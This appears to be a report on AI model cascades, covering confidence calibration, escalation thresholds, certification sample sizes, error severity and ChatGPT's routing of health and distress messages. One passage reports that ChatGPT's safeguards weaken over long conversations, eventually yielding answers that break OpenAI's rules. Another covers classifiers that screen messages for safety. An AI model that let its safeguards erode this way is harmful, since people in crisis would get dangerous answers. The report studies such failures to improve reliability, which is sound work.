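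Burleigh measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each small model passed its low-confidence cases to a larger model from the same company, using the cheapest threshold that kept the results close to the larger model's. The last column shows the change in kappa, which measures agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

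| Small model | Accuracy | AUROC | Escalated | Cost saved | Change in kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.857 | 7% | 76% | −0.017 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.757 | 47% | 49% | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 | 13% | 81% | −0.026 |

Haiku's confidence was good enough for the cascade to save 76% of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, with no statistically detectable loss, though the data are compatible with a loss of up to 0.039 from Opus's kappa of 0.819. Gemini Flash Lite was more accurate than GPT-5.4 nano, but its confidence was nearly useless. It took only three values, averaging 99.4% where the experts agreed and 98.0% where they didn't, and no threshold could bring its cascade close to the larger model. GPT-5.4 nano was too cautious, so its cascade kept the accuracy but used the larger model for almost half of the decisions.

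Some newer small models produce a useful confidence score, but an operator can't tell which ones from their accuracy. Burleigh advises testing discrimination on the task at hand, since these results cover only four mathematics problems. Opus alone disagreed with the experts on 7.1% of decisions, an error rate that may be tolerable in a school assessment but not in advice about drug doses.

### When clinical information is missing or conflicting

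Khan Academy's models judged whole conversations, but a medical service often has to answer without part of the patient's history, and its confidence should be lower when it does.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) varied the evidence in a single diagnostic problem, distinguishing Alzheimer-type decline from the memory trouble that depression can cause. The study used 45 invented cases, each worded three ways, for 135 trials. The evidence favoured one diagnosis strongly, moderately or not at all, and it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano lowered its confidence by about five percentage points when information was missing, but hardly changed it when the evidence conflicted, even though a patient with signs of both conditions is harder to diagnose.

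Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave 500 MedMCQA questions to five models in *When Confidence Fails*. One test added warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models stayed about as confident as before, which the researchers treat as a failure. But the models' accuracy hardly changed either, despite the abstract's claim that it fell. Since the questions were still complete, a model that ignored a false warning wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

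Their other test is more worrying. They removed the correct option from each question and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time, GPT-4o mini 37%, Mistral 7B 24%, GPT-5 19% and Llama 3 8B 16%. Otherwise they nearly always picked one of the wrong answers. (The patient's details were all still there, so this is really a test of whether a model notices that none of the diagnoses or treatments on offer is right.)

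GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o here because it chose "insufficient information" less often, but it would have been safer behind a confidence threshold. Its average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on only 18.6% of questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral. A cascade with a threshold of 0.80 would therefore have released more than twice as many wrong answers from GPT-4o as from GPT-5. For a cascade, accurate confidence scores matter more than how often a model chooses "insufficient information", though 18.6% is still far too high for unsupervised medical advice.

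### How a good average hides a local failure

In Nazzal's study, 108 trials had a correct diagnosis, and GPT-4.1 nano got 93.5% of them right with an average confidence of 78.4%. Its AUROC was 0.876, slightly higher than Haiku's in the Khan Academy study. An operator would conclude from these figures that the model was accurate, somewhat underconfident, and good at assigning higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

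However, all seven errors were in patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline. Five came from the nine trials in which that evidence conflicted with signs of depression, yet the model's average confidence in those nine was 72.8%. Nine trials are very few, especially since they cover only three invented patients, each described in three ways. The pattern is plausible, though, and it would lead a service to tell some people with early dementia that they were depressed.

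The average doesn't show this overconfidence because the model was underconfident almost everywhere else, and the many easy cases outweighed the few hard ones. An operator who corrected the average by adding the missing 15 points to every score would make the problem worse, raising confidence in the conflicting Alzheimer's cases to about 88% when only 44% of those diagnoses were right.

A stricter threshold could not isolate these cases either. The model got all nine trials with moderate evidence of depression and missing information right, but its average confidence in them was 71.1%, slightly lower than in the failing group. A threshold high enough to escalate most of the wrong diagnoses would also escalate many of the right ones.

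Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, explain why adjusting the scores has such limited effects. They tested eight open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on questions about medical images. All were overconfident by 19 to 34 percentage points, and the bigger models were not consistently better. A standard correction called Platt scaling cut the average calibration error of the mid-sized models from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with a fixed set of answers. It did not change AUROC, because it adjusts the scores without changing their order.

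To rank answers differently, the system needs other information about each one. Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the model's answer depended on the image, and AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average. A text service would need an equivalent, such as a check for conflicting symptoms that lowers the score or sends the case to a doctor regardless of the score. An operator also has to grade enough answers in each risky group to detect a failure confined to that group, since three patients are too few to confirm one.

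Newer models don't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5 nano, the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, was right in only 71.3% of Nazzal's trials, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.644 for detecting errors. The much stronger GPT-5.5 made no errors, so an operator can learn very little from these trials about how confident it would be when it gets a harder case wrong.

### When the larger model makes the same mistake

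Escalating a question doesn't help if the larger model also gets it wrong, even if the small model's score picks out its own errors well. In the Khan Academy study, the Claude cascade escalated 139 decisions. On those decisions, Opus had a higher kappa than Haiku (0.47 compared with 0.21), but well below its own 0.82 across all the decisions.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived an equation for this effect. It compares a cascade that escalates the lowest-scoring answers with one that escalates the same number at random. For two models, the gain in accuracy, averaged over every escalation rate from none to all, is

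a(1 − a)(A − ½) − b(1 − b)(B − ½).

The small model gets a share a of the questions right, and the larger model gets a share b right. A is the AUROC of the small model's confidence score as a predictor of whether the small model will be right, and B is the AUROC of the same score as a predictor of whether the larger model will be right.

Suppose the small model is right 70% of the time, the larger model 80%, and A is 0.85. If the score has no relation to the larger model's errors, B is 0.5 and the gain is 7.35 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects how difficult the question is for any model, B might be 0.8, which would reduce the gain to 2.55 points even though the score detects the small model's errors equally well. An operator who measures only A won't see the difference. Measuring B also requires running the larger model on the same marked questions.

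The same effect limits the gain from adding more models. Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia, short factual questions and programming, with nine ways of scoring confidence. At the same budget, two-model cascades beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points.

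Bouchard then replaced the real scores with simulated ones. When these had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only whether the current model was correct, a third model helped on four of the five tests. The benefit disappeared when the scores had the same AUROC but also reflected difficulty that all the models shared. None of the tests used medical conversations, but there is little reason to expect models' mistakes to overlap less in medicine.

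A human expert differs from the other tiers because a doctor can examine the patient or ask about the flight from Singapore. The larger model saves the doctor's fee only when it answers correctly and the service can tell that it has. Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade had no dependable way to tell on medical exam questions. If the small model is uncertain about a question, the operator should send it to a person, even if a larger model drafts the answer first, until the operator has shown that its own cascade can reliably identify correct answers.

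## BARGAIN: setting the acceptance threshold from labelled samples

Even a good confidence score needs a threshold, which an operator has to choose using a limited number of marked answers. A threshold that looks safe on a few hundred answers may be unsafe on the next million. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) describes BARGAIN, a method that chooses a threshold and limits the chance that it is a bad one. It was built for sorting large collections of documents, such as finding the court opinions that reverse an earlier ruling. It needs questions with a fixed set of possible answers, so it can't certify written advice unless someone first marks each piece of advice as acceptable or not.

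### How BARGAIN chooses

The operator states an accuracy target, such as 90%, and a failure probability δ, such as 10%, which is the chance of missing the target that they are willing to accept. BARGAIN then works as follows:

1. The small model answers every record and gives each answer a confidence score.
2. BARGAIN picks 20 candidate thresholds, spread evenly through the ranked scores, and starts with the strictest.
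3. It draws records at random from those above the threshold, has the large model answer them too, and checks whether the two answers match.
4. Once the matches are convincing enough, it moves on to the next, looser threshold.
5. When a threshold no longer looks likely to pass, it stops and uses the last one that did.

The test in step 4 works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each record that the small model's true accuracy is above the target. With a target of 90% and the largest stake the formula allows, each match multiplies the money by 1.083 and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.25. If the true accuracy is below 90%, these bets lose money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%. A threshold passes when the gambler reaches $10, which takes at least 29 matches, and more if there are mismatches. BARGAIN can check the total after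 every record without raising the chance of a false pass.

With a 90% target and δ at 10%, BARGAIN let GPT-4o mini replace GPT-4o on 48% of the court opinions, twice as many as with an older method called SUPG. On film scripts, it saved nothing with a single threshold and 11% with a separate threshold for each possible answer. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are useless, but then almost every record goes to the large model.

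### Why testing many thresholds needs a correction

hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, a published walk-through of BARGAIN, describes the procedure more simply. The operator labels about 500 records with the large model, tests every observed confidence value as a threshold, and chooses the cheapest one that meets the target. Anyone who follows this literally and just compares the observed match rates will lose the guarantee.

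If 20 thresholds all fall slightly short of the target and each has an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass 88% of the time, and the operator will adopt it. In practice the thresholds share many of the same records, so the probability is lower, but it can still be well above 10%.

The usual correction divides the failure probability among the 20 candidates, which leaves 0.5% for each. Under the inequality behind SOMA's bound, a single threshold needs 116 matches without a mismatch to pass at 90%, while each of 20 thresholds needs 265.

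BARGAIN avoids the division by testing thresholds from strict to loose and stopping at the first failure. It can end up with a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches. The chance of that is at most 10%, so the whole search has the same error limit as a single test.

### What BARGAIN counts as accurate

BARGAIN counts an answer as right if it matches the large model's answer, so when both models mistake a blood clot for a muscle strain, the wrong answer counts as right. If the large model is right 95% of the time and the final output matches it 90% of the time, as little as 85% of the output may be right.

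The target also covers the whole output, including the large model's answers, which count as right by definition. If the small model answers 500 of 1,000 records, a 90% target allows 100 mismatches, all of which can fall among those 500. The system is then "90% accurate", but people who get the small model's answers face an error rate of up to 20%, even if the large model is never wrong.

An operator can fix both problems by having qualified people label the sample and by applying the full target to the released answers alone. The statistics stay the same, but at the prices used earlier, the cost of labelling 500 records rises from about $10 with a large model to $10,000 with reviewers paid $20 per record.

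The operator also chooses the failure probability, δ. BARGAIN's successor, *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (2026), uses a δ of 25% in its experiments. A one-in-four chance of missing the target may be fine for sorting game reviews, but it is far too high for drug doses. A stricter δ requires fairly few extra labels. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the shortest passing run at a 90% target from 29 matches to 58.

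### Two related guarantees

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) also tests thresholds from strict to loose, but uses human labels. Its models predict which of two AI-written texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, stronger models take the doubtful cases, and the system gives no verdict if none of them is confident enough. The guarantee covers only the verdicts the system gives, which is closer to what a patient would want to know about an answer. With 500 labelled examples and a 90% target on summaries, the system gave a verdict in 55.7% of cases and met its target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. When Jung and colleagues instead chose the loosest threshold at which GPT-4 appeared to meet the target on the same examples, GPT-4 met it in 47.5% of trials.

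Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, apply the same kind of test to safety monitoring. A classifier that takes little compute screens messages to a language model and passes some to a larger model for a second opinion. It passes on the messages where it predicts the larger model would most improve the verdict, which needn't be the ones where the classifier is least certain. The operator can have a guarantee on either the share of messages passed on or the accuracy of the verdicts, but not both.

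With an 80% accuracy target and δ at 10%, the tested thresholds missed the target in 5.6% of 500 trials, while thresholds chosen without the test missed it in 43.6%. But in 34% of trials, no threshold passed the test. When one did, the system sent an average of 45.2% of messages to the larger model, compared with 20.8% without the test. An operator who budgets based on an untested threshold may therefore overestimate the savings from a tested one.

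| Method | What the guarantee covers | Who decides what is right | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARGAIN (Zeighami and colleagues) | Accuracy of the whole output | The large model | A random sample from the fixed collection being sorted |
| Trust or Escalate (Jung and colleagues) | Agreement on the verdicts given | A majority of human labellers, or one where only one is available | New cases come from the same source as the labelled ones |
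| Calibrate-Then-Delegate (Pona and colleagues) | Either the share escalated or the accuracy of the whole cascade | The labels in the dataset | New cases come from the same source as the labelled ones |

### How many answers to mark

To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an operator needs to mark 299 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no errors. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995 answers with no errors. At $20 an answer, marking costs about $6,000 for the first claim and $60,000 for the second. Drug-safety specialists use a shortcut called the rule of three: if none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. A service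 that wants to claim an error rate below 1% for children's doses therefore needs about 300 marked answers on that subject, with no errors.

These numbers refer to accepted answers. If the threshold accepts 60% of answers, a sample of 500 questions contains about 300 accepted ones. That is just enough to certify a 1% error rate if all of them are correct.

A good model can easily fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. The operator can plan a larger sample and allow a few errors, up to one in 473 answers or three in 773. With the 773-answer sample, the same model's chance of passing rises to about 46%.

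The operator has to fix the sample size in advance. If the operator finds one error in 299 answers and then continues to 473, the model gets a second chance to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%. BARGAIN's betting test lets the operator keep sampling, but even a model that makes no errors then needs 397 answers to pass instead of 299.

### Rare, severe errors

When errors are rare, finding none in a random sample is weak evidence of how often they occur. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers using a 520-prompt test to judge whether a model causes harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would still give the higher one a 44% chance after 520 harmless answers.

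A better approach is to sample the topics where severe errors are likely. For example, 1% of the questions to a medical service might involve blood thinners, and the small model might give dangerous advice on 2% of those and on no others. That is one dangerous answer in 5,000. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about ten on blood thinners, and 82% of the time it would include no dangerous answers. A sample of 1,000 questions on blood thinners would include about 20. Multiplying that 2% rate by the topic's 1% share of questions gives the overall rate.

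Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, automated this search on templates of school mathematics problems with changeable names and numbers. Errors were heavily concentrated in certain values. In one problem about juggling, 82% of the mistakes by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The method finds such values, tests them more often, and reweights the results to estimate the overall error rate. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling. Medical questions don't come as templates, so an operator would need clinicians to suggest where to look. Targeted sampling also can't rule out dangerous errors in places nobody thought to check, so some random sampling is still necessary.

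BARGAIN has a similar difficulty with rare cases, such as messages that describe an emergency. An operator might want to catch 90% of these without flagging too many harmless messages. Zeighami and colleagues proved that no method in a broad class of sampling methods can guarantee this on every dataset without raising many false alarms when the cases are rare. In their tests on ImageNet, a collection of pictures, only 0.1% belonged to the wanted category. With the strict guarantee, only 0.1% of the flagged pictures belonged to that category, which is no better than flagging every picture.

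A relaxed version raised this to 97.8%, but its guarantee may not cover wanted cases in score ranges where such cases are rare. That would be dangerous in medicine, because the guarantee may exclude a patient with a swollen calf and breathlessness if the small model gives the case a low score.

### When the questions or the model change

An unchanged threshold can become unsafe if the service's users change, because even a good original sample may no longer represent them. In the earlier example about medicines, a quarter of the answers on children's doses were wrong, compared with 2.8% of the others. If answers on children's doses grow from 10% to 40% of those released, perhaps because a parenting site links to the service, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 11.7%.

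*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) certifies separate thresholds for the kinds of change its designers expect, and switches to the most cautious one when an alarm detects any other change. It offers no guarantee for unanticipated changes, because none is possible. A threshold may still work in practice after a change. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries, took thresholds set on one collection of documents and applied them to another, in 20 combinations. The failure rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of them and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had been stricter than necessary, which left some room for error. *CARE* still recommends recalibrating for each new setting, since the formal guarantee no longer applies.

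Changing the model has the same effect. *Continual Calibration* (2026) found that an old threshold can fail badly after further fine-tuning, but setting a new threshold for the fine-tuned model can restore the intended reliability. This is a particular problem for SOMA because it fine-tunes the small model during each conversation, so a threshold certified beforehand was set for a different model.

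Even a change meant as an improvement can invalidate the certificate. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Deferral to Learning*, set a threshold with Jung and colleagues' procedure and then let the small model consult a growing library of the larger model's solutions. They proved that the limit on the error rate gets tighter if this help reduces mistakes, but an operator has to check that it does. Operators can use live monitoring to detect such changes in a running service.

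### When a more accurate model does more harm

A single error rate counts a wrong date and an invented court ruling the same. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Jason Wang (2026) graded the severity of errors by 21 open models. DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 14B both gave faulty answers to 58.6% of a deliberately difficult set of questions, but for each extra point on a four-point severity scale, the fitted number of errors fell by a factor of 13 for Ministral and only 4.5 for DeepSeek. These figures are weaker evidence that equally accurate models differ in severity than they appear, because on a simpler measure, the share of errors that were severe, few such pairs differed by even one percentage point.

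A clearer example comes from Phoebe, a company whose software helps home-care agencies fill shifts. For each open shift, an AI agent decides which caregivers to contact, one at a time. The live system uses GPT-5.4 nano. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, Keegan Wang (2026) trained the open model Qwen3 8B on 11,621 of the recorded decisions and tested it on 880 others. The tuned model costs a small fraction as much to run, but it had not yet gone live. A professional scheduler reviewed 192 of the test cases without knowing which model had made each decision, and Wang weighted the results to represent all 880.

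| | GPT-5.4 nano | Tuned Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Wrongful approvals (share of caregivers the scheduler would reject) | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Wrongful rejections (share of caregivers the scheduler would approve) | 9.8% | 2.4% |

The tuned model is more accurate overall because it wrongly rejects far fewer caregivers, but it also approves more caregivers whom the scheduler would not contact. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

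The accuracy figures imply that the scheduler would reject about 355 of every 1,000 caregivers. Replacing GPT-5.4 nano would then raise wrongful approvals from 71 to 97 per 1,000 decisions and cut wrongful rejections from 63 to 15. With about 26 more wrongful approvals and 48 fewer wrongful rejections, the change does more harm than good if a wrongful approval is more than about 1.8 times (48/26) as harmful as a wrongful rejection.

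A wrongful approval could easily cost more than that. When an agency has hundreds of caregivers to choose from, overlooking a suitable one may hardly matter, while sending someone with a known conflict could upset or endanger a client. If a wrongful approval costs $50 and a wrongful rejection $10, the tuned model adds about $840 in losses per 1,000 decisions but saves at most $7.50 in computing. The break-even ratio also depends on the mix of caregivers. At an agency where the scheduler would reject only 10% of them, the same error rates would give a break-even ratio of 9.

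The figures are rough, because they come from one scheduler and fewer than 200 cases. Wang also observes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than the models do, even when all the candidates are suitable, so some of the "wrongful" approvals may be harmless. But if a medical service had the same error rates when deciding which callers could safely wait for an appointment, the choice would be fairly clear, because missing an emergency is far more than 1.8 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

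Comparing the tuned model only with GPT-5.4 nano would have hidden the problem. Measured against the recorded decisions, the tuned model's wrongful approval rate was 23.2%, and GPT-5.4 nano's was 21.8% when Wang reran it on a sample of the same cases. GPT-5.4 nano repeated its original decision only 72.7% of the time, so it would also have failed a 90% agreement target.

One version of BARGAIN sets a target for the approvals alone. By the scheduler's standard, the share of approvals that were wrong rose from 10.8% to 13.3%, so a limit of 12%, checked against human labels, could have stopped the replacement. To certify that a model wrongly approves fewer than 1% of unsuitable caregivers, an agency would need 299 cases that a scheduler would reject, and the model would have to approve none of them. At Phoebe's rejection rate, a scheduler would have to review about 840 randomly chosen cases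 to find that many.

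## ChatGPT: which model answers a health or crisis question

Phoebe's agent makes one kind of decision repeatedly, so its mistakes are fairly easy to count. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, answers questions about anything from bike routes to chest pain. OpenAI counts a billion weekly users in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). It has moved them between cheaper and stronger models for two separate reasons. It sent some questions to a slower model because they looked difficult, and some messages to another model because the writer seemed to be in distress. One router did both jobs for a while, but OpenAI changed the two kinds of switching at different times.

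### Switching for difficulty

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models under one name. A fast model answered most questions, and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, answered the harder ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness, which answers users preferred, and when users switched models.

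People's preferences are a weak guide to whether a medical answer is correct. A man who believes a wrong answer about his blood-pressure tablets won't switch models, so the router would learn to treat the fast model's answer as adequate.

When a user reached a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model took over. The switch did not depend on the question, so a user who asked about the same rash twice in one day could get an answer from the full model and then one from the mini version. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the full reasoning model answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly without web search. Its mini version answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, which implies that it declined about half. Giving fewer correct answers but also fewer false ones is reasonable for a substitute, provided the user then asks someone else.

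The router brought stronger models to people who had never looked for them. According to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, republished by Willison (2025), the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on Plus, a paid plan. Many users still disliked the router. They felt they had lost control, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them, according to *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI fixed faults in the routing, brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users, and added manual settings, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes.

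On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. The fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, now answered unless the user selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on a report in WIRED, gives two more reasons. Reasoning models cost more to run, and an unnamed source said that long waits for them had reduced daily use. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

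If free users went back to their old habits, about six in every hundred lost a stronger answer they had been getting automatically. They could still ask for it through the menu, but they would have to know that the question was hard. Someone who thinks a sore calf is a pulled muscle, when it could be a blood clot, would see no reason to ask.

Users who chose from the menu didn't always get a large model either. From March 2026, free users who chose Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and paying users fell back to the same model when they reached their limits. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for Free and Go. Luna is smaller than the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Sol. Text chats became unlimited, and a new Think button gave Luna more time to answer without switching to a larger model. Free users previously got the full fast model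 until they reached a limit, then a smaller one. Now the small model answers from the first message, so the free service is a case of fixed replacement.

The defaults have changed as follows:

| Date | Free and Go | Plus and Pro | Who chooses more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, then a mini version after a usage limit | GPT-5, then a mini version after a usage limit | The router, or the user |
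| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 with the router | The user on Free and Go, mainly the router on Plus and Pro |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | The user |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, or possibly still GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol | The user |

The last row is uncertain because OpenAI's pages conflict. Its release notes for October 7, 2026 list GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users, but a help page from later that month, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna. For paying users, MacRumors (2026) reported on November 23 that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol had reached ChatGPT's ordinary chats. Either way, only paying users get the larger model, and everyone else gets the smallest.

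OpenAI has also given free users new reasons to bring it serious questions. A Health area, which began in January 2026, can read a person's medical records, and in October a Finances area that reads bank and investment accounts opened to free users in the United States. The release notes describe the data these areas can use, but they don't promise a stronger model for the answers. (The legal status of health chatbots is a separate matter.)

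### Switching for distress

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to persuade to ignore them.

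The test had begun by late September. In a statement that Willison (2025) republished, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system judged each message separately and switched models only temporarily. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers much more than acute distress.

On October 3, less than a week later, OpenAI began routing messages that showed distress to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, instead of the slower, stronger reasoning model. The change applied when a user had chosen the automatic setting or any non-reasoning model. OpenAI had retrained Instant to recognize distress and judged that it now handled such messages as well as the reasoning model did.

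Safety routing probably ended for Free and Go users in December 2025. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had removed it along with the difficulty router, and that the company cited GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gave the same account, but both articles follow WIRED's story, so they aren't independent confirmation. OpenAI's own note mentions only switching "for reasoning". Plus and Pro users kept the router after December, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it still redirects messages that show distress.

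From December, routing made little practical difference for most free users, because the router had been sending these messages to Instant since October and a newer Instant now answered everything by default. Routing could still have helped paying users who had selected an older model such as GPT-4o, until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI's September plan also included a form of escalation to a person. The system would notify parents who had linked their account to their teenager's when it detected that the teenager was in acute distress.

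### The October 2025 results

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives test results for the retrained model, comparing the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 Instant. Language models graded the answers, and the score is the share that didn't break OpenAI's content policies.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
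| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

On the first test, the share of bad answers fell from 72.7% to 7.4%. But OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Choosing cases this way makes any new model look better, because answers vary from run to run and even the old model would probably do somewhat better on a second attempt at the cases it had failed.

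Two other estimates show smaller improvements. OpenAI estimated that, in real traffic, answers on difficult mental health topics fell short of its standards 65% less often. Experts who rated answers in difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones than with an earlier model. The experts found the smallest improvement, but these figures come from different comparisons, so they can't be strictly ranked.

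The results in the addendum show that Instant improved a great deal. But neither version tested is a reasoning model, so the results don't support OpenAI's claim that Instant had become as good as GPT-5 Thinking, which was the reason for changing which model answers.

Crisis messages are also hard to find and count. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a billion weekly users, that would be 700,000 people. Certifying an error rate below 1% requires 300 such messages, and a random sample would need about three million messages to include that many. An operator therefore has to search for crisis messages with a detector, which will miss some.

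### Telling users which model answered

ChatGPT named the active model only if the user asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that many paying customers were angry about being switched from their chosen model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. The Decoder noted that users had identified a separate safety model, which OpenAI's September announcement had not named.

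OpenAI argued in its defense that every answer should follow its published rules for model behavior, and that switching models for sensitive topics resembles switching for hard questions. This is a fair argument for switching, because a person in crisis may be in no condition to choose a model, and someone attached to an overly agreeable one could choose badly. It is a weaker argument for telling people about the switch only when they ask.

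False alarms probably explain much of the anger. Suppose a detector catches every message with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Because only one message in 10,000 has those signs, it would flag about 100 ordinary messages for each real one. Nearly everyone it moved to another model would be a false alarm, such as someone sad about a breakup or writing a dark short story. A wider trigger such as "emotional topics" would match more genuine cases, but switching models would do little to help in many of them.

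There may be a good reason not to interrupt someone in distress with a notice that the system has classified them as a risk. A small label under each answer naming the model would avoid that interruption and help anyone investigating a bad answer later. Khraishi and colleagues' advice to record which model wrote each turn also applies here, because users who report dangerous advice can't help much with finding the cause if they don't know which model gave it.

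Even an accurate label can be incomplete. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at its Extended setting, and it restored the old level on February 4. For more than three weeks, people using the same model and setting got less reasoning than before. Some of Anthropic's switches between models in 2025 were also accidental. A name like "GPT-6 Luna" also means nothing to most people. They would learn more from a statement that a smaller model wrote the answer and that it makes more mistakes on medical questions, with a figure.

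### How much the model matters for health answers

OpenAI has published one comparison that comes close to such a figure. In an internal test on medical, legal and financial prompts that called for factual detail, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. For every 100 faulty answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna would produce 38 and Sol 32, so Luna produces about 19% more than Sol. The Decoder complained that free users were getting a weaker model, which is true compared with Sol.

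OpenAI gave only relative figures, so the absolute gap between Luna and Sol depends on how often the old model was wrong. If 10% of the old model's answers contained an error, Luna's rate would be 3.8% and Sol's 3.2%, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. If a Sol answer costs two cents more, the acceptance rule favors Luna only where an error costs less than about $3.30. Many of the errors may be trivial, such as a wrong year, but a wrong dose costs much more than $3.30.

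Counting factual errors also misses answers that leave something out. "Rest the calf, apply ice and avoid running for a week" contains no false statement, but following it could kill the woman with the blood clot. The NOHARM study suggests that omissions are the larger part of the problem.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on questions that doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists about real patients. The July 2026 version has 100 cases in ten specialties, with details altered to protect the patients. Each case also has ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Across the cases, the researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors from a panel of 29 rated each action on a nine-point scale, from severe harm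 if it is taken to severe harm if it is omitted. A mistake counted as severe only if all three rated it severe.

The main analysis covered 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing for the patient could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

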